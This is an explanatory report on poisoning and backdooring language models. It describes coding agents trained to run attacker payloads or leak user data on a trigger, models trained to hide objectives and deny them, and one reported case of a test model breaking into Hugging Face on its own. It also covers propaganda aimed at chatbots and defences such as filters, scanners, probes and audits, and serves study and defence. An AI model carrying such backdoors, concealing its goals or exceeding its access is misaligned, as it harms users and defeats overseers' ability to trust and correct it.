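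On tasks similar to the training data, the backdoors worked 85.9% to 100% of the time at the two main poison rates. A harder test used five popular open-source projects that were not in the training data. The attack never worked on these projects with about 240 poisoned examples or fewer (at most one for every ten clean ones), although the team tried only one payload at these low rates. With 600 poisoned examples, the average success rate was between 32.7% and 63.4%, depending on the model and payload. With 1,200, it was between 84.1% and 94.8%.

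In simpler fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the models, payloads and training methods differ, but it suggests that an agent working through many steps in unfamiliar code is harder to backdoor reliably. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is also a reason to be cautious about success rates measured on prompts that resemble the poison.

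These agents write out their reasoning before they act, and in the successful attacks they explicitly mentioned the trigger and the payload there. When the researchers left these mentions out of the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Anyone who read the reasoning would therefore notice this version of the backdoor, though few users read all of it.

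The backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. The team then applied a short period of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks, which raised the score to 40.9%, while the backdoor still had a success rate of 96.2%. Syros and colleagues conclude that this training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the larger model that is true only if one excludes tasks that ran out of time. Its overall score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after the extra training, a drop that a user might well notice when comparing it with the original model.

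How often the backdoors worked depended heavily on the harness. The team had built the poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In one comparison, the larger model's backdoor worked 91.0% of the time in Claude Code, 77.0% in an open-source tool called Pi and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex. The smaller model's backdoor worked 97.0% of the time in Claude Code and 37.3% in Codex. The researchers also made versions that responded only in Claude Code. These worked 62.8% and 95.0% of the time there and never in Pi, even when the trigger was present. A company that tests a downloaded model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss a backdoor.

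*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft's security researchers in November 2026, addresses the same threat. It discusses how a poisoned dataset, as well as a poisoned model, can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*. An attacker who supplies only a dataset is in a weaker position, because the victim decides how to train the model and what other data to add. In *Kerkoporta* the attacker made all those decisions, so its success rates are probably higher than a poisoned dataset could achieve.

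Someone who supplies a finished model may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units in a model's network, can give a capable agent a hidden payload. Frontier agents spotted the altered weights.

### Agents that leak private data

Many assistants store facts about their users, such as names, locations and earlier conversations, to give more relevant answers. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents to look up this information and send it to an attacker's server while still answering the user's question. As in *Kerkoporta*, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, here as an assistant for a particular group of users.

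The team backdoored three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to target people who stream video, people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The triggers were words, or combinations of up to five words, that these people would naturally use in their questions, so the attacker chooses victims by the subjects they ask about.

The researchers trained each trigger on 2,500 examples with varied phrasings, then tested each combination of model and subject on 1,000 questions. They used made-up personal data and counted an attack as successful if the model requested the user's stored information and then contacted the attacker's server. The backdoor worked more than 94% of the time, and the models lost less than 1% of their score on a test of ordinary conversation. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of real users' questions, so the success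 rates may be too high for the same reason as the success rate on familiar tasks in *Kerkoporta*.

On 5,000 general questions without a trigger, the models leaked data in 0.1% to 1.2% of cases, depending mainly on how many words the trigger had. Even the lowest rate means about five leaks. These wouldn't show in the agent's answers, but a tester who recorded every connection it made would have a good chance of noticing one. An everyday trigger also leaves more evidence than a rare one, because the backdoor contacts the attacker's server every time a user brings up the subject.

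Zhang and Pei also estimated how much an attacker could learn over a longer conversation if the server's replies led the agent to ask for more details. They calculated this from success rates for single turns and did not observe any such conversations. A fully cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns, which they describe as an upper bound. If each turn had only a 25% chance of continuing the conversation on the right subject, the figure would fall to about 0.8.

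The attack requires an agent that can read private information and contact any website. According to Zhang and Pei, this combination is common when people run open-weight models on their own machines, while hosted services that restrict their agents' connections are less exposed. The experiment provides little evidence about an outsider's chances of planting the same behaviour in a frontier company's model, because the attacker did all the training.

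The *SilentCall* experiment in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) used a trigger that neither the attacker nor the user has to supply. Its agents behaved correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. From then on, they added a second tool request to the legitimate one that sent out login credentials. They did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. Testing before that year would miss this behavior unless the tester changed the computer's date. Software that checks an agent's tool requests could catch the leak once it began.

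## Attempts and incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all of the backdoors described so far. No deployed frontier model is publicly known to have carried a malicious backdoor planted through its training data. Publicly known incidents do include attempts to poison models, chatbots repeating planted falsehoods, and tampering with models and training systems. Journalists tend to call all of these "poisoning", but often nobody is known to have tampered with a model's training data.

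### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, began in January 2026 as an open attempt at sabotage. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the organisers' statement that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The organisers reportedly work for major US AI companies, but that claim comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to the technology site The Register.

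Poison Fountain is therefore clearly aimed at training data, but there is little sign that it has had any effect. The 14 documents that researchers found in Common Crawl are probably an undercount, but nobody has shown that the project has made any model worse. A few thousand pages of bad code would probably do no noticeable general damage to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community also created in January 2026, post absurd news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* gives the example of a supposed government ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. The community had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the posts are clearly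 satire. Others in the same loose movement have a more serious goal, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as feeding future models enough bad material to make them less useful.

The Reddit community's best-known success came in June 2026, when Search Assist, the AI summary feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Reddit users had made up the story, and a site called WKNA49 then published it as news. Search Assist cited that article, along with an unrelated ABC News report, which suggests that the false claim came from retrieved web pages rather than poisoned training data, although AdNews writes that the model had "absorbed" the story. The timing also suggests retrieval, because the database dates the incident to 25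 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and release it. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it fixed the result.

A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. The app must have retrieved the page through search, because a day is far too short for a page to be crawled and used to train a new model. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, therefore mislabels the case as training-data poisoning.

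Marketers have a more practical reason to plant text. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and agencies that flooded Reddit, especially a forum about biohacking, with promotional and fake posts so that ChatGPT and Google's AI search would pick up their claims. Some of these claims concern health. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poisoning groups are doing much the same thing as brands that try to improve how AI systems describe them.

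Most of these marketers are probably trying to influence search results. They can check within days whether a chatbot has started to recommend a product, while any effect on training would take months to appear and would be hard to trace to one campaign. Their posts may still end up in training data as a side effect.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It was part of the reason TildeOpen's developers screened their training data. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

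Some direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). This shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not that the Moscow-based network's operators had adopted it.

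Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading AI tools on 15 false claims that the network had spread, asking about each claim in several ways. The tools repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

A month later, a second team reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used the links to support a false claim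 in only four.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard's report, wrote five more about very specific claims in Pravda articles, and added three about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. Pravda references appeared in 14 of 160 answers (9%) to the NewsGuard questions, 20 of 160 (12.5%) to the very specific ones, and none to the well-known falsehoods. Results also varied within each group. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that NewsGuard's question about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social produced no such references.

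But the choice of questions can't explain everything. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been

21 ÷ 160 ≈ 13%

which is still far below NewsGuard's 33.5%. The rest of the difference must come from the chatbots, the date, the wording or the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues suspect the wording and the scoring. They say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the second criticism is hard to assess without the full set of questions and scoring rules, which it did not publish. Their own result is also less solid than 416 answers might suggest, because it rests on only 13 questions. A different 13 could easily have given another rate.

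Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots usually cite these sites because of a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly poor ones. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, references to Pravda would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones.

That argument is not very convincing, because successful manipulation would also show up mainly on obscure subjects, where someone flooding the web with false claims has little to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. An analysis in Lawfare describes how propagandists repeat a story across fringe sites until it dominates the search results for its particular terms. The same answer can therefore result from both a data void and deliberate manipulation.

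### Later audits, and the question of training

Audits in 2026 have not produced an agreed rate either. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's summary, *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 52% refuted them, and a further 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning where they came from.

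In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*. It tests two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and deliberately concentrates on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

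| Audit | Models | Answers | Subjects | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | not given in the public summary | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | claims from one sanctioned organisation | about 17% |
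| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 128 per model | contested claims in data voids | 70% and 71% |

These figures mostly reflect how the auditors chose their questions, so they can't be read as a trend. The highest rate comes from an audit that looked for the models' weakest subjects, and the lowest from one that included famous falsehoods. None of the figures estimates how often an ordinary user would see a planted claim.

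Greene and Shapiro (2026) built an automated system for auditing chatbots because they thought earlier studies had used too few questions and models. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, they found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. This was true of questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, and even more so of general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

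Even a perfect estimate of that rate wouldn't show whether anyone had poisoned the models' training data. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* attributes NewsGuard's results to crawlers collecting Russian propaganda for training. But Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network is infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning what the chatbots find when they search. GDI also describes retrieval, and Demos calls the tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model fetches documents before answering.

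A link to a Pravda site is good evidence that the chatbot found the site through search, but it doesn't show what the model learned in training. A false answer without such a link is harder to interpret. The model may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, or gone along with a leading question. Most of the 21 false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues had no such link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda references came from Copilot. The data therefore don't rule out an effect on training, even though the paper presents its results as evidence against grooming.

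A better test would use the same questions with web search switched off, and compare models trained before and after the network began mass publishing. It would also include similar false claims that the network never published, to measure how often a model agrees with any plausible falsehood. Even then, the source of a claim would be uncertain because the network copies other outlets, and a model could have learned the same claim directly from Russian state media.

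The network's text is very probably in some training data, since there is a lot of it and researchers have found a lot of other state media in open datasets. It is unknown whether the text changed any model's beliefs. Controlled experiments with planted claims suggest that it could, but that post-training can remove much of the effect.

### Tampering inside development pipelines

The clearest public case of sabotage inside an AI company happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It denied rumours that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

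The company's statement described interference with training jobs, not poisoned data or a backdoor. The case is still relevant to data poisoning because it confirms that an insider with ordinary access was willing and able to sabotage training. An insider with the same access who wanted a hidden effect instead of a visible failure might have been much harder to catch.

An attacker could also poison a model through an outside supplier of training data. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier, had kept confidential documents about its clients' projects in online files that anyone with the link could open. In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training examples, confirmed a breach that came through a compromised open-source package. Both cases involved exposed information. To poison a model this way, an intruder would also have to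 change examples or grades before delivery and get those changes past the customer's checks.

In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). An intruder who could alter files on Hugging Face might reach many developers at once, though a break-in is not evidence of poisoning.

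Anyone can upload a model to a public hub, so attackers don't have to break in. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by late November. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would not refuse requests. The attacks used the chat template, a small script that formats each conversation for the model. Two of the models came with hidden software for remotely controlling a Windows computer, and the other three used the template to make coding agents download and run the attacker's script.

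These attacks involved no training data, despite the word "poisoned" in that headline. The instructions were in a file that the model's software reads every time the model is used, so the method resembles prompt injection more than poisoning, and it is easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files from a backdoor that the model learned in training. Security software can look for the malware as it would in any other download. A learned backdoor is spread across the same numbers that make the model work, so the five cases in 3.27 million don't show how many models on the hub have one.

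### Demonstrations with open-weight models

Several security specialists have shown how easily someone could make such a model. In a July 2026 demonstration that attacked no users, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a hidden flaw in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep.

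*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Paxton-Fear trained a model to write insecure code. She first fine-tuned it to write code in a different style, and it kept doing so even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a security flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The model repeated the flaw in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones, which agrees with most of the results of Bowen and colleagues.

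Ten examples is fewer than Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable backdoor in a chatbot, and far fewer than the hundreds that *Kerkoporta* needed on unfamiliar projects. But those researchers mixed their poison with clean data and wanted the payload to appear only after a trigger, which is harder than teaching a model one bad behavior that it shows all the time. Antipov gives no success rates, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

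Others have used narrower conditions. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a model that stole data through an email tool when it worked on drug development. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models fine-tuned with backdoors to add potentially malicious code only when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of their kernel changes contained such code, and the models behaved normally on every other task in the test. The makers of an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, put an altered model on a public hub, but they had edited its weights directly rather than poisoning its training data.

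All of these demonstrations, like *Kerkoporta*, concern the risk of downloading a stranger's model, not an outsider's chances of poisoning a frontier company's data. The $100 also covers only the cheap part of the attack, because the attacker would still have to persuade people to use the altered model instead of the original.

### How much the absence of known cases tells us

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. The statement is more credible because Semgrep sells security products and would have an interest in reporting such a case. It doesn't cover the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. No one has publicly reported a malicious backdoor in those either, but outsiders are much less likely to find one.

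The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against a backdoor if a backdoor would be likely to become public. If false reports are rare enough to ignore, the absence of any report reduces the odds that a backdoor exists by the same percentage as the chance that it would have become public. A 90% chance would reduce the odds by 90%, while a 10% chance would reduce them by only 10%.

For a backdoor to become public, someone has to set it off, someone has to notice, an investigator has to trace the behaviour to the training data, and somebody has to publish the finding. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, then

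d = 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

The 50% is only an illustration, but it shows how a few uncertain steps can make silence nearly worthless as evidence.

How likely a backdoor is to be discovered depends heavily on its payload. An agent that sends files to an attacker's server leaves network records, and a company that loses data has good reason to investigate. If a backdoor of this kind were in a popular model and triggered often, somebody would probably have found it by now. A secret phrase that unlocks harmful answers could go unnoticed for years. Fortune (2025) similarly says that subtle damage to a model's abilities is harder to detect than damage that stops the model from responding.

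Tracing the cause may be the hardest step. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that outside auditors usually cannot access the training data, even for an open-weight model. A user who gets insecure code from an assistant will normally assume it is an ordinary mistake. Semgrep notes that logs don't help much because they record requests and answers but not changes to the weights.

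Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the sabotage only in October, after rumours had spread online. A developer that finds poison before releasing a model has no outside victim to notify, and may worry that publishing the details would help the next attacker. Some practitioners report in surveys that their organisations have suffered poisoning attacks, but these reports rarely include enough detail for anyone to check them.

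The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that crude, widespread poisoning has not caused serious harm through the main commercial models. It is weak evidence against a single careful attack, particularly by an insider or a government that has planted a backdoor but not yet used it.

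## Tests of whether poison can be found and removed

Developers can try to keep poison out of the training data, search the finished model for a backdoor, or restrict what a poisoned model can do. Researchers have tested the second approach far more than the other two.

### Keeping poison out of the data

Ordinary quality filters reject most pages with comments, but they don't single out the ones with planted comments. Graf and colleagues therefore propose three measures aimed at planted comments, but they have not tested any of these measures.

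The software that converts web pages to plain text could drop comments or filter them more strictly. Dropping them would probably remove little text, since only 3.4% of pages in the team's sample had comments. Forums consist entirely of users' posts, though, so they would need a different rule.

A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare a page's copies from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so the comparison can't identify poison, but it shows which text to hold back or examine. The method doesn't help with a new page on an attacker's own site, which has no earlier copy.

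Website operators could help prevent poisoning. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress, a popular publishing system, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments. If WordPress required an account by default, or limited how fast one visitor can post, most of these pages would be harder to poison.

*AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties from the think tank IAPS, also recommends auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. A developer who has found one poison document could use these records to trace everything else from the same source, along with every model trained on it, though the records don't detect poison themselves.

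They could also settle disputes about past incidents. IAPS states that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. If confirmed, this would be the first known case of poisoning in a deployed model. But DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text took effect through training.

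### How good a filter has to be

In the gibberish experiment, 250 poison documents were enough and 100 were too few. If an attacker plants N documents, a filter that lets no more than 100 through must catch at least this share of them:

1 − 100 ÷ N

| Documents planted | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 500,000 | 99.98% |

These figures are averages, so a filter expected to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents will let through more than 100 about half the time. To make that unlikely, it would have to catch about 66%.

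A filter that wrongly rejects 0.1% of the clean documents in a training set of 10 billion discards 10 million of them. Losing them would probably do the model little harm, unless they were mostly on one subject or in one language. But nobody could read 10 million rejected documents to find 250 poisoned ones, so the developer might block an attack without learning of it.

The calculation assumes that the filter misses each document independently. But documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches 60% of poisoned documents on average might catch nearly everything from some attackers and nearly nothing from others. The threshold of 100 also comes from one simple backdoor and may not hold for others.

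Hu and colleagues argue that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning that they must catch almost all the poison. One reason is that a small amount may be enough. Their agent attack used 500,000 documents, but the smallest number that had any effect was 2,500, so a filter that caught 99.5% of the poison could still leave enough to have an effect. Another reason is that a filter may have little to recognise, since their most effective poison was ordinary prose and one of their triggers was an ordinary file path.

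However, even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to plant more documents. If it catches a share r of the poison, the attacker must plant 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as many, which is 2.5 times as many at 60% and 25 times as many at 96%. By the earlier estimate, planting 250 documents takes about 6,500 comments on other people's pages. A filter would raise that to about 16,000 comments at 60% and 160,000 at 96%. This could stop someone working alone, but a government with its own network of websites could probably still plant enough documents. Whether a filter needs near-perfect recall therefore depends on how much the attacker can plant.

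### Searching a finished model for a trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five chatbots. The organisers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and poisoned 25% of the human feedback for each, so that a secret string made the model comply with harmful requests. Entrants received the models' weights, a set of requests and a separate model that scored how harmful an answer was. They knew that every chatbot had a backdoor, and a month before the deadline the organisers told them that the triggers contained no spaces and some were readable English.

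Trying every possible string was infeasible, because even five tokens allow more than 10²² combinations. Of the 12 entries, one recovered a trigger exactly and got another right except for its final punctuation mark. The two best entries compared the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. The models had started out identical, and the trigger's tokens were unusually common in the poisoned data, so those tokens' embeddings had changed the most. For four of the models, this comparison narrowed the winning team's search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62.

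Few defenders have several versions of a model with different backdoors to compare. But a developer can compare its post-trained model with the version from before post-training, which might reveal poison added in between.

The contest included no clean models, so it couldn't measure false alarms, but two findings give some reason to expect them. On one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. On another, even random strings made the answers noticeably less safe. A string that produces harmful answers therefore shows that a model is vulnerable, but not that anyone poisoned it.

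Microsoft researchers built a scanner that doesn't require a second model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that the defender has only the model's files and doesn't know the trigger or the payload. The scanner first gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting their fine-tuning data, and they recite poisoned examples more often than clean ones. The scanner then looks for recurring strings in this output, puts each candidate x in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

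L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

A low score suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, and in a backdoored model this is surprisingly little. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which usually falls when a trigger appears. The divergence term is lower when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less probable. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

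The team tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had been backdoored to output a fixed hostile sentence. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. The scanner often works without the exact trigger, because fragments can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

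Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 21%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). The scanner is meant for large public collections of models such as Hugging Face, which has 3.27 million. At that scale, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 33,000 models wrongly flagged.

The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. The team measured the similarity of answers to detect the fixed sentence and counted security flaws to detect the insecure code, so a payload that leaks files would need another test. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model might not reproduce a few hundred poison documents from pretraining as readily. Microsoft adds that the scanner can't examine a closed model through its public interface, though the model's developer could run it internally.

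*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a model may reveal a trigger much less readily when the trigger is a subject or tone instead of a fixed phrase, although the paper did not test the full scanner.

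Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the fact that once a backdoored model begins a fixed payload, each word strongly predicts the next. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes a test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Three were closed OpenAI models that the testers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, so scanning doesn't always require the weights. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own poisoned models, it detected fewer than its creators' results had suggested. Among the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, it detected 77%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner.

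It may even be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the weights of two small models, the larger with a few hundred million parameters, to score every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test cases, which makes the result more convincing. The method was less reliable against an attacker who had prepared for it. Some token will also score highest in a clean model, so a practical scanner would need a way to decide when to raise an alarm.

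### Reading a model's internal activity

A defender can also look for signs that a backdoor is active by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of this research, reports that probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen triggered case had a better than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes worked even though the researchers had built them from general examples that didn't contain the trigger.

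Such a probe isn't much use for scanning, because the tester has to supply an input that activates the backdoor. It is more promising as a monitor in a deployed model, where the attacker supplies the trigger. But the AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms the monitor would raise, because that depends on the score set as the alarm threshold. For an agent that handles a million requests a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day.

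*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares internal activity between models. This method would suit a company that has fine-tuned a model it already trusts, since it can compare the versions from before and after fine-tuning. Someone who has only the suspect model would have nothing to compare it with.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

Auditors often don't know whether to look for a trigger. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams could work out what was wrong with a model without being told.

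Researchers continued the pretraining of an Anthropic model on invented documents claiming that the reward models that score answers during RLHF have 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. It then also exploited the remaining ones, which it knew about only from the documents. Like the prose in Hu and colleagues' agent attack, the planted documents stated a supposed fact instead of showing the behaviour.

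Four teams investigated the model:

| Team | Access | Total hours of work | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | weights and training data | 31 | yes |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no tools for reading internal activity | 10 | yes |
| 4 | conversation with the model only | more than 70 | no |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviour, checked which features became active and found one linked to the invented documents. The third team wrote the beginnings of some of the model's replies and noticed that the continuations kept mentioning reward models. It planned to search the training data for that term, but just before it ran the search,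 a coincidence in the names of fictional people led it to the documents.

About 450 of the 4.5 million texts that the teams received were planted, or one in 10,000. That is close to the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but a frontier developer would have to search a collection thousands of times larger. The planted documents also stated the key information outright, which made them easier to find. Marks and colleagues found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the fastest team's internal tools if the auditor had a rough idea of what to look for. Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods reliably by hours taken, but the failure of the team without training data or weights is still informative.

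A larger test used an AI agent as the auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in about 37% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in just over 50% with the best tools.

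The agent could submit up to ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. It easily found flattery, which appeared in almost every conversation, but even with this generous scoring it often missed behaviours that depended on the situation, including secret loyalty. This is discouraging for backdoor detection, because backdoors also depend on the situation.

The best tools had a second model write varied prompts for the model under investigation. One model's hidden behaviour was to give enthusiastic feedback only to Anthropic researchers. When a tool prompted it to invent user messages, it wrote some from people at Anthropic, and these exposed the behaviour. Tools that read internal activity had mixed results. Some produced useful evidence, but the investigating agent failed to interpret it. Others caused the agent to pursue false leads. As in the audit by Marks and colleagues,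 every model tested had something hidden, so neither study measured how often an auditor would report a problem in a model that had none.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. They give the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor delivers a classifier h and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the contractor can alter any application x very slightly, producing an application x′ that reverses the decision:

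h(x′) = −h(x)

where 1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier.

The first result shows that if a bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the contractor can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so finding even one such input would be as hard as forging a signature.

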